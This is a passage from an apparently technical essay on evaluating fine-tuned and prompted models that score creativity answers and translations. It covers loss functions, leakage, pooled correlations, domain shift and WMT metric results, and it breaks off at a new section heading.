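The ratings don't separate quality from rater bias. In the metaphor data, word count correlated at .51 with the human ratings. Perhaps people who write longer metaphors have better ideas, or perhaps raters are impressed by detail. Telling these explanations apart would require varying the length of a metaphor while keeping the idea the same.

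### Writing the score as text

Ocsai's developers trained it to write its rating as text, with a number such as "2.2" after the prompt and the answer. The usual loss for this kind of training is cross-entropy, which is the sum, over the tokens of the correct number, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token.

*REAL* (2026) criticizes cross-entropy because it treats all wrong ratings as equally wrong, however far they are from the correct one. Suppose the correct rating is 4. One model gives a probability of .6 to 4 and .4 to 5, while another gives .6 to 4 and .4 to 1. Both have a loss of −ln .6 = .51, although 1 is much further from 4 than 5 is.

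The defect matters less over many examples because, as Lukasik and colleagues note, cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies with which the ratings occur. A well-trained model therefore has information about the whole distribution, and a user who takes only the most probable number loses much of it. In their example, a model gives a product review a probability of .3 for one star, .3 for three stars and .4 for five. The most probable rating is 5, but the mean is 3.2.

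The remedy is to weight each possible score k by its probability:

ŷ = Σ k × p(k)

This weighted average estimates the same mean that squared error leads to. The Creativity Byte's *Can You Trust AI Scores?* (2026), a newsletter from the makers of Ocsai, gives the example of using a paperclip to remove grout, which human experts rated 2.5. Ocsai's top guess was 2.2, with 2.6 equally likely, and the weighted average of all possible scores was 2.5. Across the makers' test data, weighting raised the correlation with human judges from .781 to .812. *Know When to Trust*, the underlying paper, used more than 20,000 answers and reached .823 with further techniques, including combining several models. Weighting requires no new training, and Jędrusiak's *'Open Scoring' API Client*, software for using Ocsai, turns it on by default.

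*TRACT* (2025) notes that a weighted score can still have a high error when the model was trained with cross-entropy alone. Regression-aware fine-tuning therefore trains the model on the squared error of the weighted score, (y − Σ k × p(k))², where y is the human rating and p(k) is the probability the model assigns to score k. *REAL* describes a version that adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss. In Su and Lease's comparison, their separate output layer still did better, with Pearson correlations 10.2% higher in relative terms.

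### Learning from pairs

Some datasets contain only preferences, so there is no number to predict. The standard approach gives each text a score s and uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human choice. If both texts have the same score, the probability is .5 and the loss is .69. The loss falls to .13 if the preferred text scores 2 points higher than the other, and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The largest corrections therefore come from pairs the model ranks in the wrong order.

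The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it, and a score of 3 means nothing on its own. The size of a difference reflects the share of raters who prefer one text to the other. If 75% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when A's score is ln(0.75/0.25) ≈ 1.10 higher than B's. Biases that raters share also remain in the scores, because they affect which text people choose.

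COMET's ranking version used a different loss, which trained it to place the vector of the better translation closer to the source and reference vectors than the vector of the worse one, by a fixed margin. In seven of eight language pairs with English as the source, this version agreed with people better than the two versions that predicted scores. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because the ranking version was also the only one trained on the kind of judgement used in the test.

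Developers can also train a language model to read both texts at once and answer with a single token, "A" or "B", using cross-entropy on that token. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models of this kind and the best Bradley–Terry models both matched readers' preferences on 78% of story pairs. Writing out reasoning before answering lowered accuracy to 72%.

A Bradley–Terry model scores 1,000 answers in 1,000 runs, whereas direct verdicts on every pair would take 499,500. The verdicts may also change when the two texts swap places, or contradict one another, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The Elo system from chess can turn a sample of verdicts into a score for each answer. Every answer starts with the same number of points, and after each comparison the winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the result was unexpected. Elo calculates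 each answer's chance of winning with the Bradley–Terry formula, but expresses the scores in different units.

Researchers with numerical ratings can fine-tune a model to predict them, or convert them into pairs and fine-tune it to pick the higher-rated answer. *The Scientific Creative Thinking Test (SCTT)* (2026) presents a creativity test for science and a version of the language model Llama 2 trained to score it. On answers to this test, Llama 2 models fine-tuned with LoRA reached a correlation of .74 with human ratings when trained to predict the rating, and .69 when trained to choose the more creative of two answers, with the choices combined by Elo. Using a model with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion brought no meaningful improvement.

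The figure may be lower because converting ratings into pairs discards information. Ratings of 2 and 4 produce the same label as ratings of 2.9 and 3.0, although the second difference may be noise. Disagreement between the human judges also limited the results. The judges disagreed most about the most creative answers, and the models' predictions were also least reliable for those answers.

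## Agreement with raters on held-out text from the same source

Developers usually test a scoring model first on texts that closely resemble its training data. In the original study of Ocsai, *Beyond Semantic Distance* (2023), Organisciak, Acar and colleagues fine-tuned several language models on 27,217 answers to the alternate uses task, pooled from nine datasets. The best model, GPT-3, reached a correlation of .81 with human ratings of new answers, compared with .20 for semantic distance.

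Much of this ability seems to come from pre-training. Luchini, Moosa and colleagues recount in *Automated Assessment of Creativity in Multilingual Narratives* (2025) that the correlation stayed above .75 when the developers used only 6,000 training answers. GPT-3 reached .70 without fine-tuning, using only 20 example answers in its prompt.

### New answers, new people and new prompts

The difficulty of such a test depends on how researchers divide the texts. A split by answer assigns each answer at random, so someone who wrote ten answers will probably have some in both the training and test data. A split by person keeps all of a person's answers in the same set. A split by prompt reserves all the answers to certain prompts for the test, so a model might have to rate uses for a fork after training only on uses for bricks and ropes.

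Goecke, DiStefano and colleagues split their data into training and test sets by answer in *Automated Scoring of Scientific Creativity in German* (2024). They asked 1,272 pupils, aged about 11 to 18, why a classroom might be 4°C warmer than it had been 19 years earlier. One answer the researchers quote as highly creative was that a supernatural person from another dimension had made the sun hotter. The pupils gave about 15 answers each, so most pupils with answers in the test set probably had answers in the training set too.

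Luchini and colleagues used five-sentence stories that had to include three given words. In their English data, 153 people wrote stories for seven prompts. The researchers held out every story for one prompt ("year", "week", "embark") and divided the remaining stories individually between training and test sets. The model agreed with raters about as well on the held-out prompt as on new stories for prompts it was trained on. But the same people wrote for all seven prompts, so the held-out prompt did not test the model on new writers.

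The researchers did test on new writers in their eleven-language data, because each person wrote only one story. All 1,638 stories responded to the same prompt. The researchers divided them into five parts and trained five models, each on four parts plus the English training stories. They then tested each model on the remaining part.

| Test | Training texts | New to the model | Correlation with ratings |
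|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai, unusual uses | 27,217 | Answers | .81 |
| Goecke and colleagues, German science | 9,400 | Answers | .80 |
| DiStefano and colleagues, metaphors | about 2,700 | Answers | .72 |
| The same metaphor model | about 2,700 | Prompts | .68 |
| Luchini and colleagues, English stories | 598 | Answers | .81 |
| The same English story model | 598 | One prompt | .80 |
| Luchini and colleagues, eleven languages | about 1,900 | Stories and their writers | .72 to .87 |

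The metaphor figures are for RoBERTa. GPT-2's correlation fell rather more on unseen prompts, from .70 to .63. Among the eleven languages, Chinese had the lowest correlation and English and Polish had the highest. These figures are rough because there were only about 150 stories per language. The 95% confidence interval for Chinese, for example, runs from .63 to .79.

For the English stories, the correlation was .88 on the 83 validation stories, which were used to choose the settings, and .81 on the 172 test stories. Some of the difference may be due to chance. Goecke and colleagues tried 230 combinations of settings, but their validation set was larger, with 1,341 answers, and the correlation barely changed between validation (.81) and test (.80).

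Training on a dataset doesn't guarantee high agreement on the rest of it. Ocsai 1.5, a later version for several tasks and languages, was trained on data in every language it was tested in. In his *FAQ about Ocsai 1.5*, Peter Organisciak gives correlations for the alternate uses task that range from .75 for German to .46 for Hebrew and .27 for Arabic. He names right-to-left languages as the main concern, but the direction of writing can't be an obstacle in itself, because Luchini and colleagues' multilingual model reached .76 for stories in Hebrew and .83 for those in Arabic.

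### What a correlation of .8 means

A correlation of .8 leaves 1 − .8² = 36% of the variance in ratings unexplained. If ratings and predictions both follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of pairs that the model puts in the right order is

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

which is about 80% for r = .8 and 56% for semantic distance at r = .2. A model with r = .8 is less dependable at picking out the best answers. Of the tenth of answers that it scores highest, only about 56% would be in the raters' own top tenth.

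Some of the unexplained 36% is noise in the ratings. In the German science data, the ratings had a reliability of .742, which puts the noise ceiling for a model's correlation with them at √.742 = .86. Even a perfect model could have explained only 74% of the variance, and Goecke and colleagues' model explained 64%. Based on simulations, they had expected a reliability of .82. They paid each of 40 raters for an estimated two and a half hours to score about 1,570 answers, which allows less than six seconds per answer and may partly explain the lower reliability.

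The story model for Chinese had a correlation of .72, well below the ceiling for any of the eleven languages. The reliability of the average ratings ranged from .75 to .88, so the ceilings were between about .87 and .94.

In the English stories, word count alone also predicted the ratings, correlating at .55 with ratings of new stories and .63 with ratings on the unseen prompt. A measure of semantic distance designed for longer texts reached only .34 and .53. The fine-tuned model did better than both measures, but its lead over word count was much smaller than Ocsai's lead over semantic distance.

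*Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (2026), a review of creativity research, suggests a correlation of .70 between automatic and human scores as a rough minimum for research on groups. It cautions that a correlation does not make the two kinds of score interchangeable. Using automatic scores to assess individuals would require evidence about the size of the errors for each person and how often the scores lead to wrong decisions, and the review finds that this evidence is lacking.

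### Pooling answers to different prompts

A single correlation across all prompts can be high even if the model cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. Suppose a test has two prompts with equal numbers of answers, and the ratings average 2 for one prompt and 4 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1 within each. A model that ignores the answers and always predicts the prompt's average rating would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the ratings.

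The overall mean is 3, and both prompt means are 1 point away from it, so the variance between prompts is 1. Adding the variance of 1 within prompts gives a total of 2. The predictions have a variance of 1, and their covariance with the ratings is also 1, so

r = 1 / (√1 × √2) = .71

Within either prompt, all the predictions are the same and the model cannot rank anything.

A model with the opposite fault also has an r of .71. It ranks the answers to each prompt perfectly, with the right spacing, but misses the difference between the prompts, so the variance of its predictions and their covariance with the ratings are again both 1. This model would be excellent for a psychologist who gives every student the same prompt, while the other would be useless.

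Most real models will be somewhere in between. If a model's predictions are well calibrated, it gets both prompt means right, and its correlation within each prompt is w, the pooled correlation in this example is

r = √((1 + w²) / 2)

A pooled correlation of .80 therefore needs a within-prompt correlation of only .53.

This problem cannot affect the German science result, since all the answers were to one prompt, or the results in eleven languages, since Luchini and colleagues used one prompt and calculated a separate correlation for each language. The correlation of .80 on the held-out English prompt also comes from a single prompt, so it is more informative than the slightly higher .81 on the mixed test set. Ocsai's .81 covers many objects and nine datasets, so differences between objects, or between strict and lenient laboratories, may contribute to it. DiStefano and colleagues used z-scores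 to remove differences in average rating between their datasets, but any differences between prompts within a dataset remain.

### Answers that appear in both training and test data

Test results are too high if the model has already learned the ratings of some test texts. This problem, called leakage, happens easily in creativity data because people often have the same idea. When Goecke and colleagues removed repeated answers, the number of answers fell from 18,314 to 13,423.

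According to Organisciak, earlier versions of Ocsai treated only identical answers as duplicates, while the procedure for Ocsai 1.5 also catches answers that differ only in form, such as "paperweight", "Paperweight" and "Weight (paper)". He tested an older model on the newer English test data, excluding any answers it had been trained on, and its correlation was .601, compared with .773 for Ocsai 1.5. He attributes the older model's low score partly to the stricter removal of duplicates and partly to more varied answers. Ocsai 1.5 had also been trained on other answers from the same datasets, which gave it an advantage, so the gap between the two models doesn't measure leakage alone.

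Whether to remove duplicates depends on the purpose of the test. Organisciak wants to know whether a model can judge ideas it has not seen, and accuracy on familiar answers doesn't measure that. But a teacher's next class will suggest "doorstop" again, and a model that has memorized the right score for it will be useful there. A test that keeps the duplicates estimates accuracy in that class better, if the class repeats old ideas about as often as the test answers do.

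When the data are split by answer, the same person's answers can also end up in both the training and test sets. The German science model did not receive the pupils' names, but a pupil who blamed aliens for the heat in one answer may have done so again in another, in which case the training data would contain something close to the test answer. I doubt this explains much of the agreement, because the multilingual story models reached similar correlations without any writer appearing twice.

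### An audit of image-captioning benchmarks

The audit *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) measured how much leakage can matter for models that predict how people would rate a caption for an image. Most of the human ratings used to train and test these models come from three recent collections, Polaris, Nebula and Spica. Each has its own training and test data, but their makers built them one after another and reused some of the same images and ratings.

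Zhang and colleagues computed a code from the pixels of each image, because the same image could appear under several file names. They counted a caption as a duplicate if both its text and its image's code matched. The Spica training data contained 68.4% of the ratings in the Polaris test data. Also counting images saved in a different form and captions that differed by a few characters raised this share by less than one percentage point.

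The researchers then retrained Pearl, a model whose developers had used the Spica data, without any of the captions in the test sets. Its Kendall's tau on the Polaris test fell from .613 to .576. Having less training data could alone explain this fall, so they looked at parts of the test data separately. The original training data had raised Pearl's tau by .064 on duplicated captions but by only .012 on new images. When they removed the same amount of similar data but kept the duplicates, the advantage on duplicated captions remained. It also grew with each pass through the training data, from .025 to .104, as one would expect if Pearl was memorizing ratings.

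Removing the duplicates changed the ranking of models considerably. Pearl came 12th on the Polaris test but would have come first with the duplicates included. The top three places went to prompted judges that received the image, the caption being judged and some captions written by people. A simple linear formula applied to the output of pre-trained models came fourth, ahead of Pearl and two other specialized scoring models, Polos and DENEB.

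Leakage affected DENEB less. Its training data, Nebula, included half of the Polaris test ratings, but DENEB gained less than .01 from them. Nebula contained each duplicated caption once, with an average rating, whereas Spica stored every rating separately, so Pearl was trained on each duplicated caption about six times per pass. Zhang and colleagues trained the same small network on each collection to separate the effect of the data from that of the model. The network gained .084 from the duplicates in Spica and .032 from those in Nebula.

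Each original paper tested its model on data that overlapped little, if at all, with the model's training data. The problem of overlap arose when later researchers tested these models on other collections. It could arise in creativity research too. Ocsai 1.5 was trained on openly available datasets, including data from DiStefano and colleagues, so anyone who compares it with another model on those data needs to check which answers were in its training data.

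The audit also found a problem much like the pooling problem. About a quarter of the ratings in the Polaris test data are the lowest possible score, mostly for captions that don't belong to the image. These captions are easy to tell from the rest, and separating them accounted for about 70% of the best model's tau. Models with similar scores on the full test differed much more in how well they ranked acceptable captions.

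### Scoring people instead of answers

Averaging over a person's answers can considerably raise the correlation between a model's scores and human ratings. Suppose ratings have a variance of 1, of which .2 comes from differences between people and .8 from differences among the same person's answers. Suppose also that a model's score is the rating plus an unrelated error. If the correlation is .8 on single answers, the error has a variance of 1/.64 − 1 = .56.

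Over 16 answers per person, the average ratings have a variance of .2 + .8/16 = .25, and the average errors have a variance of .56/16 = .035. The correlation across people is then

r = √(.25 / (.25 + .035)) = .94

Even a model with a correlation of only .20 for single answers would reach .38 across people.

This calculation assumes that the errors in a person's answers are independent. If a fifth of the error variance were shared across each person's answers, as a bias toward long answers might be, the correlation across people would be .80, no higher than for single answers.

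Ocsai's correlation with human ratings can be much higher for people than for single answers, as its results in Polish show. In *Lost in Translation?* (2023), Zielińska and colleagues compared its scores with human ratings of more than 6,000 answers from two groups of 195 and 404 people. The correlations for single answers ranged from .56 to .95. For people in the larger group, who had thought of uses for a brick, a can and a rope, the correlations were .96 and .98 with two versions of Ocsai. These correlations are all between latent variables, which exclude much of the measurement error, so they aren't directly comparable with the .81 from the original study.

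### Creative achievement outside the test

A scoring model that agrees with raters about people may still say little about what those people do outside the test. Suppose the raters' scores correlate at .3 with creative achievement. If the model's scores correlate at r with the raters' scores, their correlation with achievement must lie within

.3r ± √((1 − r²)(1 − .3²))

For r = .8 this range runs from −.33 to .81, and even for r = .96 it runs from .02 to .56. The extremes are unlikely, but researchers cannot rule them out from agreement with raters alone, so they have to measure the relation with achievement directly.

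*Investigating the Validity Evidence of Automated Scoring Methods for Divergent Thinking Assessments* compares human ratings with scores from Ocsai, another scoring model called CLAUS, and three general-purpose models (GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5), using answers from 300 people who completed five alternate uses tasks. It measures how strongly each set of scores is related to outside criteria. The general-purpose models did as well as the human raters or slightly better, especially when a person's score came from their three best answers. This is good evidence for prompted judges, but it doesn't show that models fine-tuned on ratings do equally well.

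Such research often uses modest outside criteria. *Investigation of Response Aggregation Methods in Divergent Thinking Assessments*, another study of 300 people, compared test scores with measures from the same period, including real-life creative behaviour. This is easier than predicting what people will achieve years later.

In *Establishing the behavioral feasibility of a structured story-generation paradigm for neurophysiological research* (2026), language models' creativity scores for stories showed no clear relation to outside criteria. The scores correlated at −.03 with an inventory of creative activities and achievements, and at .25 with people's ratings of their own creativity. The second correlation was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The reported p-values imply a sample of about 60 people, so the true correlation with the inventory could plausibly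 be anywhere from about −.28 to .23. A study would need almost 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of .2.

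## Agreement on new prompts, populations, languages and domains

Most people who use a scoring model apply it to texts that differ from its training data. A psychologist may need to score answers about a different object, from younger people or in another language, and might have given human raters different instructions. Ocsai's correlation of .81 with human ratings on held-out answers from its own datasets is therefore a poor guide to its agreement with raters in a new study.

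### What can change

A model trained on squared error approximates m(x), the average rating that the training raters would give a text x. When only the texts change, the raters' standard stays the same, so m(x) is still the right prediction, but the model has to extrapolate. Suppose ratings rise by a quarter of a point per word, from 1.25 for one word to 3.5 for ten, and further words add nothing. A model that learned a straight line from answers of up to ten words would be accurate on those answers, but it would predict 6 for a twenty-word answer that the raters would give 3.5.

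The relation between text and rating can also change, for example if a new panel, unlike the training raters, marked down the hovering brick because it would not work. A model that predicted the training raters' ratings perfectly would still be wrong about the new panel's.

A change in how raters use the scale is a milder problem. If the new panel is simply stricter, the model still ranks items correctly but scores them too high.

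| What changes | Example | Can unrated text help? |
|---|---|---|
| The texts | Uses for a fork, after training on bricks and ropes | Yes, in principle |
| The relation between text and rating | Raters begin to consider whether an idea would work | No |
| The use of the scale | A stricter panel gives every answer a lower number | Only to rank answers within the new batch |

Unrated text is cheap to collect. Developers can continue pre-training on it, so that the model represents the new vocabulary better, or give more weight in fine-tuning to the rated texts that most resemble it. Neither method adds any information about the raters. A panel that rewards novelty and a panel that also rewards usefulness could receive the same answers, so the answers alone don't show which panel's ratings the model should predict.

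A user can at least convert the model's scores into ranks within the new batch. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition for automatic metrics at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. One team converted COMET's scores into ranks, separately for each language pair. This raised agreement with people from .709 to .716 on which translation system was better. Agreement on translations of the same text stayed at .539, because ranking does not change their order.

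Developers who have ratings on several scales can name the scale in the model's input. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025) describes a translation metric whose input includes a label for the type of score to predict, either an overall quality score or a score based on marked errors. This works only for scales in the training data.

Real datasets usually differ in several of these respects at once, and a lower correlation does not show which is responsible. The correlation can also fall when the model is as accurate as before, because the new answers are more alike. Suppose the part of the ratings that the model predicts has a variance of .64 and the model's errors have a variance of .36, which gives r = √.64 = .80. In a new study with more similar answers, the predictable part has half the standard deviation, so its variance is .16. If the errors stay the same size, the correlation falls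 to √(.16/.52) = .55.

### German answers from eight studies

*Scoring German Alternate Uses Items Applying Large Language Models* is the largest test of creativity scoring on new data. In it, 2,320 adolescents and adults suggested uses for 15 objects. After removing invalid answers, the researchers compared human ratings of the remaining 48,507 with scores from three models. Ocsai 1.6 is a version of GPT-4o mini fine-tuned on about 27,000 rated answers. CLAUS is a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa whose developers used answers in 12 languages, including German. The third model was GPT-4, which was prompted to score the answers.

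To keep differences between objects and laboratories out of the result, the researchers fitted a model of the form

rating = (study level + object level) + (study slope + object slope) × score + error

after dividing both ratings and scores by their standard deviation for each object in each study. The slopes can then be read much like correlations.

| Model | Overall | Range across 8 studies | Range across 27 combinations of object and study | 95% prediction interval for a new study |
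|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ocsai | .66 | .52 to .79 | .43 to .91 | .48 to .84 |
| GPT-4, prompted | .55 | .34 to .70 | .20 to .84 | .32 to .79 |
| CLAUS | .46 | .36 to .51 | .26 to .66 | .36 to .55 |

Ocsai's .66 is well below the .81 from its original study, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the German analysis largely removes the differences between objects and datasets that may have raised the .81. Noise in the German ratings explains little of the gap, because their reliability of .79 to .90 puts the noise ceiling between about .89 and .95.

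For a laboratory planning a ninth study, the prediction interval of .48 to .84 is more useful than the average correlation. If ratings and scores are bell-shaped, Ocsai puts about 66% of pairs of answers in the right order at a correlation of .48 and about 82% at .84. The laboratory cannot know in advance where in this range its correlation will fall. The interval is also somewhat uncertain because it rests on only eight studies, and it does not cover every object, since Ocsai's correlation for car tyres was .43.

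Ocsai and GPT-4 both did worst on the study that included car tyres, but CLAUS had its highest correlation of the eight studies there, at .51. Noisy ratings would have lowered all three correlations, so something else about this study must have affected the models differently. The researchers did not establish what. They suggest several reasons why results varied across studies, including the participants' ages, the rating instructions and the objects. Some objects draw more creative answers, which spreads the ratings out. Instructions to produce as many ideas as possible yield many plainly uncreative answers, on which people and models easily agree.

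Translating the answers into English did not help much. The researchers used DeepL, an automatic translation service, and a student who checked 1,000 of the translations found only 2.4% inappropriate. Ocsai's overall correlation still fell from .66 to .60, and its prediction interval widened to between .29 and .90. The correlations for GPT-4 and CLAUS hardly changed, at .54 and .47. For Ocsai, translation seems to have lowered the correlation more than scoring in English raised it, if it raised it at all.

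Ocsai also gave 37.8% of the German answers the same score, 2.3. For the English translations, 94.2% of its scores were 1, 2 or 3, so it could not distinguish between many of the answers. It gave consistently lower scores to uses for bricks and knives. The correlations in the table allow for this, because the analysis gives each object its own level. But if a psychologist asked one class about bricks and another about spoons, the model alone could produce a difference between the classes' scores.

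The researchers also treated each model as one more member of the rating panel. In the five studies with at least three raters, they calculated how strongly each rater's scores correlated with the panel's total. The correlation averaged .74 for the human raters, .80 for Ocsai, .74 for GPT-4 and .66 for CLAUS. Ocsai was the best rater in two of the five studies and the weakest in one. GPT-4 was the weakest in one and never the best, and CLAUS was the weakest in four.

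This is an easier standard to meet than agreement with a panel's average, and the models could also give finer-grained scores than the raters, who used a five-point scale. The researchers conclude that a model can replace a single rater but not necessarily a whole panel, which seems right for Ocsai. The comparison is dated as evidence about prompted judges because it used a GPT-4 model from late 2024 and one simple prompt.

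### New objects and younger writers

A prompt about a new object is one of the easier changes for a fine-tuned model to handle. The model receives the object's name with the answer, and it has already learned the normal uses of objects such as forks and tyres in pre-training. If the same laboratory rates the new answers, the rating standard also stays the same.

The RoBERTa metaphor model and the English story model lost little agreement on the held-out prompts described earlier. In the original Ocsai study, Organisciak and colleagues reported that the model transferred well to objects missing from its training data. This is good evidence that fine-tuning on ratings teaches a model more than which uses are good or bad for the specific objects it was trained on.

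The German results are consistent with this but less decisive. Ocsai reached at least .65 in 14 of the 27 combinations of object and study, compared with 6 for GPT-4. Even Ocsai's worst result, .43 for car tyres, was above the .41 that semantic distance achieved for German in earlier work. All three models exceeded .60 for spoons, but none reached .50 for books. The researchers mention exposure to an object during fine-tuning as one possible reason for such differences, but did not test it.

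In Polish, where the language and the raters also changed, Ocsai's correlations for single answers ranged from .42 to .72 depending on the object. The same study reported the correlations of .56 to .95 given earlier, which exclude much of the measurement error. Researchers who use raw scores can expect correlations closer to the .42 to .72 range.

All three changes can occur with children's answers. The texts differ because children use different words and make different mistakes than adults. Raters may judge whether an idea is surprising for a child, which changes the relation between text and rating. They may also use the scale differently, as Dumas and colleagues' raters did compared with the German raters.

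Goecke and colleagues' model agreed well with ratings of pupils' answers, so young people's writing is not in itself too difficult for a scoring model. But the model had been trained on pupils' answers too, so the result doesn't show how well a model trained on adults' answers would do. Noise in the ratings need not prevent strong agreement either, since the average ratings in Dumas and colleagues' data are reliable enough to allow a correlation of up to .92.

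The change in the raters' standard is harder to overcome. Suppose raters give an eight-year-old's idea one point more than the same idea from an adult, and the model receives only the text. If it is trained on equal numbers of both, its best prediction is half a point too low for the child and half a point too high for the adult. Better language ability would not help, because the model isn't given the writer's age.

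A test could show whether poor agreement comes from this problem or from unfamiliar wording. Researchers would train a model on adults' answers and have one panel rate new answers from adults and children without knowing who wrote them. A second panel would know the children's ages and judge each idea by what is usual at that age. If the model agreed well with the first panel on the children's answers but poorly with the second, the cause would be the second panel's different standard rather than the children's wording.

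### Translation metrics on biomedical text

Translation researchers have much larger sets of ratings, so they can study a change of domain in more detail. In 2022, the organizers of WMT's metrics competition recommended fine-tuned metrics such as COMET, which they called "robust to different domains". That year's test texts came from news, social media, online shopping and conversations. However, WMT reuses many of its domains from year to year, and fine-tuned metrics are trained mainly on ratings from earlier WMT conferences.

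Zouhar and colleagues tested the claim on abstracts of biomedical papers. They collected about 25,000 judgements of translations by 21 teams' systems in 11 language pairs. The annotators had experience with medical translation and marked each error. The researchers also commissioned new reference translations, because non-native speakers or machines might have written the original ones.

A metric's Kendall's tau on the biomedical data is not directly comparable with its tau on the WMT data, because the translations differ in quality. In the biomedical data, 72% of the segments had no errors, against 45% in the WMT data, but the faulty ones had more serious errors. Zouhar and colleagues therefore measured how far each metric's tau exceeded a baseline, the average tau of three metrics that compare only the words or characters in the texts. BLEU counts word sequences that a translation shares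 with the reference, chrF counts shared character sequences, and TER counts the edits needed to turn the translation into the reference.

| Metric | Trained on ratings of translations? | Tau, WMT | Tau, biomedical | Lead over baseline, WMT | Lead over baseline, biomedical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface baseline | No | .142 | .168 | | |
| BERTScore | No | .216 | .227 | .074 | .059 |
| Prism | No | .216 | .242 | .074 | .074 |
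| COMET, overall scores | Yes | .309 | .284 | .167 | .116 |
| COMET, error-based scores as well | Yes | .328 | .249 | .186 | .081 |
| BLEURT | Yes | .214 | .100 | .072 | −.068 |
| GEMBA, prompted | Not for this task | .280 | .159 | .138 | −.009 |

BERTScore compares token vectors from a pre-trained model, and Prism uses the probabilities of a paraphrasing model. Neither is trained on ratings, and both kept most or all of their lead, while the fine-tuned metrics lost much of theirs. GEMBA, which prompts a general language model, also lost much of its lead, but the cause is unclear because that model's training data are secret.

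The comparison assumes, as Zouhar and colleagues state, that a change of domain doesn't affect the surface metrics and that equal differences in tau mean equal differences in performance. The first assumption looks doubtful in their data, because BLEU's tau rose from .134 to .213 while TER's fell from .140 to .100. Against TER alone, the lead of the COMET model trained on overall scores would have grown slightly, from .169 to .184. The other COMET model's lead would still have shrunk, but only from .188 to .149. The new reference translations may also have favoured BLEU and chrF, which depend heavily on a good reference.

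In a further experiment that doesn't rely on the baseline, Zouhar and colleagues trained COMET with and without biomedical judgements and tested it on the same biomedical translations. Its tau was .287 after training on WMT data alone, .313 with 1,000 biomedical judgements added, and .328 with 6,000. COMET can therefore learn to rate biomedical translations better, and the first 1,000 judgements provided well over half of the gain. The added judgements contain both new texts and the annotators' standard, so the experiment doesn't show which of the two COMET had lacked.

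Training on unrated text did not have the same effect. The researchers continued pre-training XLM-RoBERTa, the model underlying both BERTScore and COMET, on biomedical text that included three million lines in English and German. BERTScore improved, but COMET did not. Improving the underlying model on medical language was evidently not enough to improve a metric whose scoring was trained on other ratings.

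Most of COMET's agreement with human ratings on biomedical text came from training on ratings from other domains, and little of it was lost in later fine-tuning. Its biomedical tau was .071 before any training on ratings, .282 after one pass through the overall scores from WMT, and .270 after eight further passes through the error-based scores.

In absolute terms, COMET was also the best metric on the biomedical data before any training on biomedical judgements, at .287 against .267 for the best version of Prism. A translator of medical abstracts who switched to BLEU because of the larger gap would probably get worse scores.

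### A gain on news and a loss on TED talks

Fine-tuning can also reduce agreement outside the training domain. In *SESCORE2*, Xu, Qian and colleagues (2022) built a translation metric that needs no human ratings. They took ordinary sentences, found similar ones in a large collection, and used the differences to create realistic mistakes. A program labelled each mistake as minor or major, mainly by the probability a language model assigned to the changed words, and the metric was trained to predict the total penalty.

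The researchers then fine-tuned it on human ratings of news translations, 350,000 for English and 59,000 for German. They tested both versions on translated news and TED talks, which are more informal and less fluent than the news.

| Metric | Tau, news | Tau, TED talks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEScore2 before fine-tuning | .287 | .265 | .022 |
| SEScore2 after fine-tuning | .312 | .229 | .083 |
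| COMET | .300 | .240 | .060 |
| BLEU | .130 | .103 | .027 |

The talks were somewhat harder for every metric, but fine-tuning raised SEScore2's agreement on news and lowered it by a larger amount on the talks. This compares two versions of one model on the same translations, so no surface baseline is needed. The fine-tuning ratings were overall quality scores, while the test used experts' error marks. That was true for both kinds of text, so it can't easily explain why agreement fell only on the talks.

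Fine-tuning on WMT ratings improved COMET on biomedical text, whereas fine-tuning on news ratings made SEScore2 worse on the talks. These results are compatible because COMET's output layer had learned nothing about quality beforehand, so almost any ratings would help. SEScore2 could already evaluate translations in general, and fine-tuning could weaken that ability. Developers who fine-tune a capable general model today are closer to the situation with SEScore2.

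### What WMT found in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, WMT's results no longer supported a simple claim that fine-tuned metrics are robust. The test covered 16 language pairs, many of them new, and used longer passages chosen because they were hard to translate. Lavie and colleagues report that three metrics with no training on ratings were the most accurate at judging single segments. YiSi-1, which compares vectors as BERTScore does, scored .558, chrF .554 and BERTScore .553. A COMET model from 2022 scored .539. GPT-4.1, used as a prompted judge, scored .489, slightly below a control metric that uses neither the source text nor the reference (.494).

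For ranking whole translation systems, the order was quite different. GPT-4.1 came first with .849, while chrF had .789 and COMET .709.

Lavie and colleagues call the segment results surprising and do not claim to have explained them. They point to the difficult texts, the long passages and the greater variety of languages, all of which make the test less like the data used to fine-tune the metrics. Changing the statistic for comparing systems made almost no difference. COMET's weak result on systems, though, seems to have come mainly from including translation systems that had probably been tuned to score well on COMET. When the organizers left these out, COMET rose to .770, close to chrF's .786.

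The success of the surface metrics also depends on good references. chrF's agreement on systems was .152 lower for language pairs with poor references than for those with excellent ones, while COMET's was only .043 lower. The 2025 ranking therefore gives a laboratory without good human references little reason to prefer chrF.

Some systems in the competition translated into the wrong language or script. For example, some translated English texts into Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the instructions required Cyrillic. A reader of Serbian could find such a translation good in a setting without that requirement. A second human annotator identified the disastrous translations into Serbian with an F1 score of 86%, a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. The best prompted judge reached 74% and COMET 42%, even with the cut-off most favourable to each metric.

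WMT (2026) made judging translations in context a main focus of that year's competition. The conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page lists the findings under the subtitle "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues similarly found in *CompactQE* that prompted open models of under 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of translation systems better than fine-tuned metrics did. Prompted judges were already strong at ranking systems in 2025, so this result doesn't show whether they have overcome their weakness on single segments.

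### Judges that learn one format

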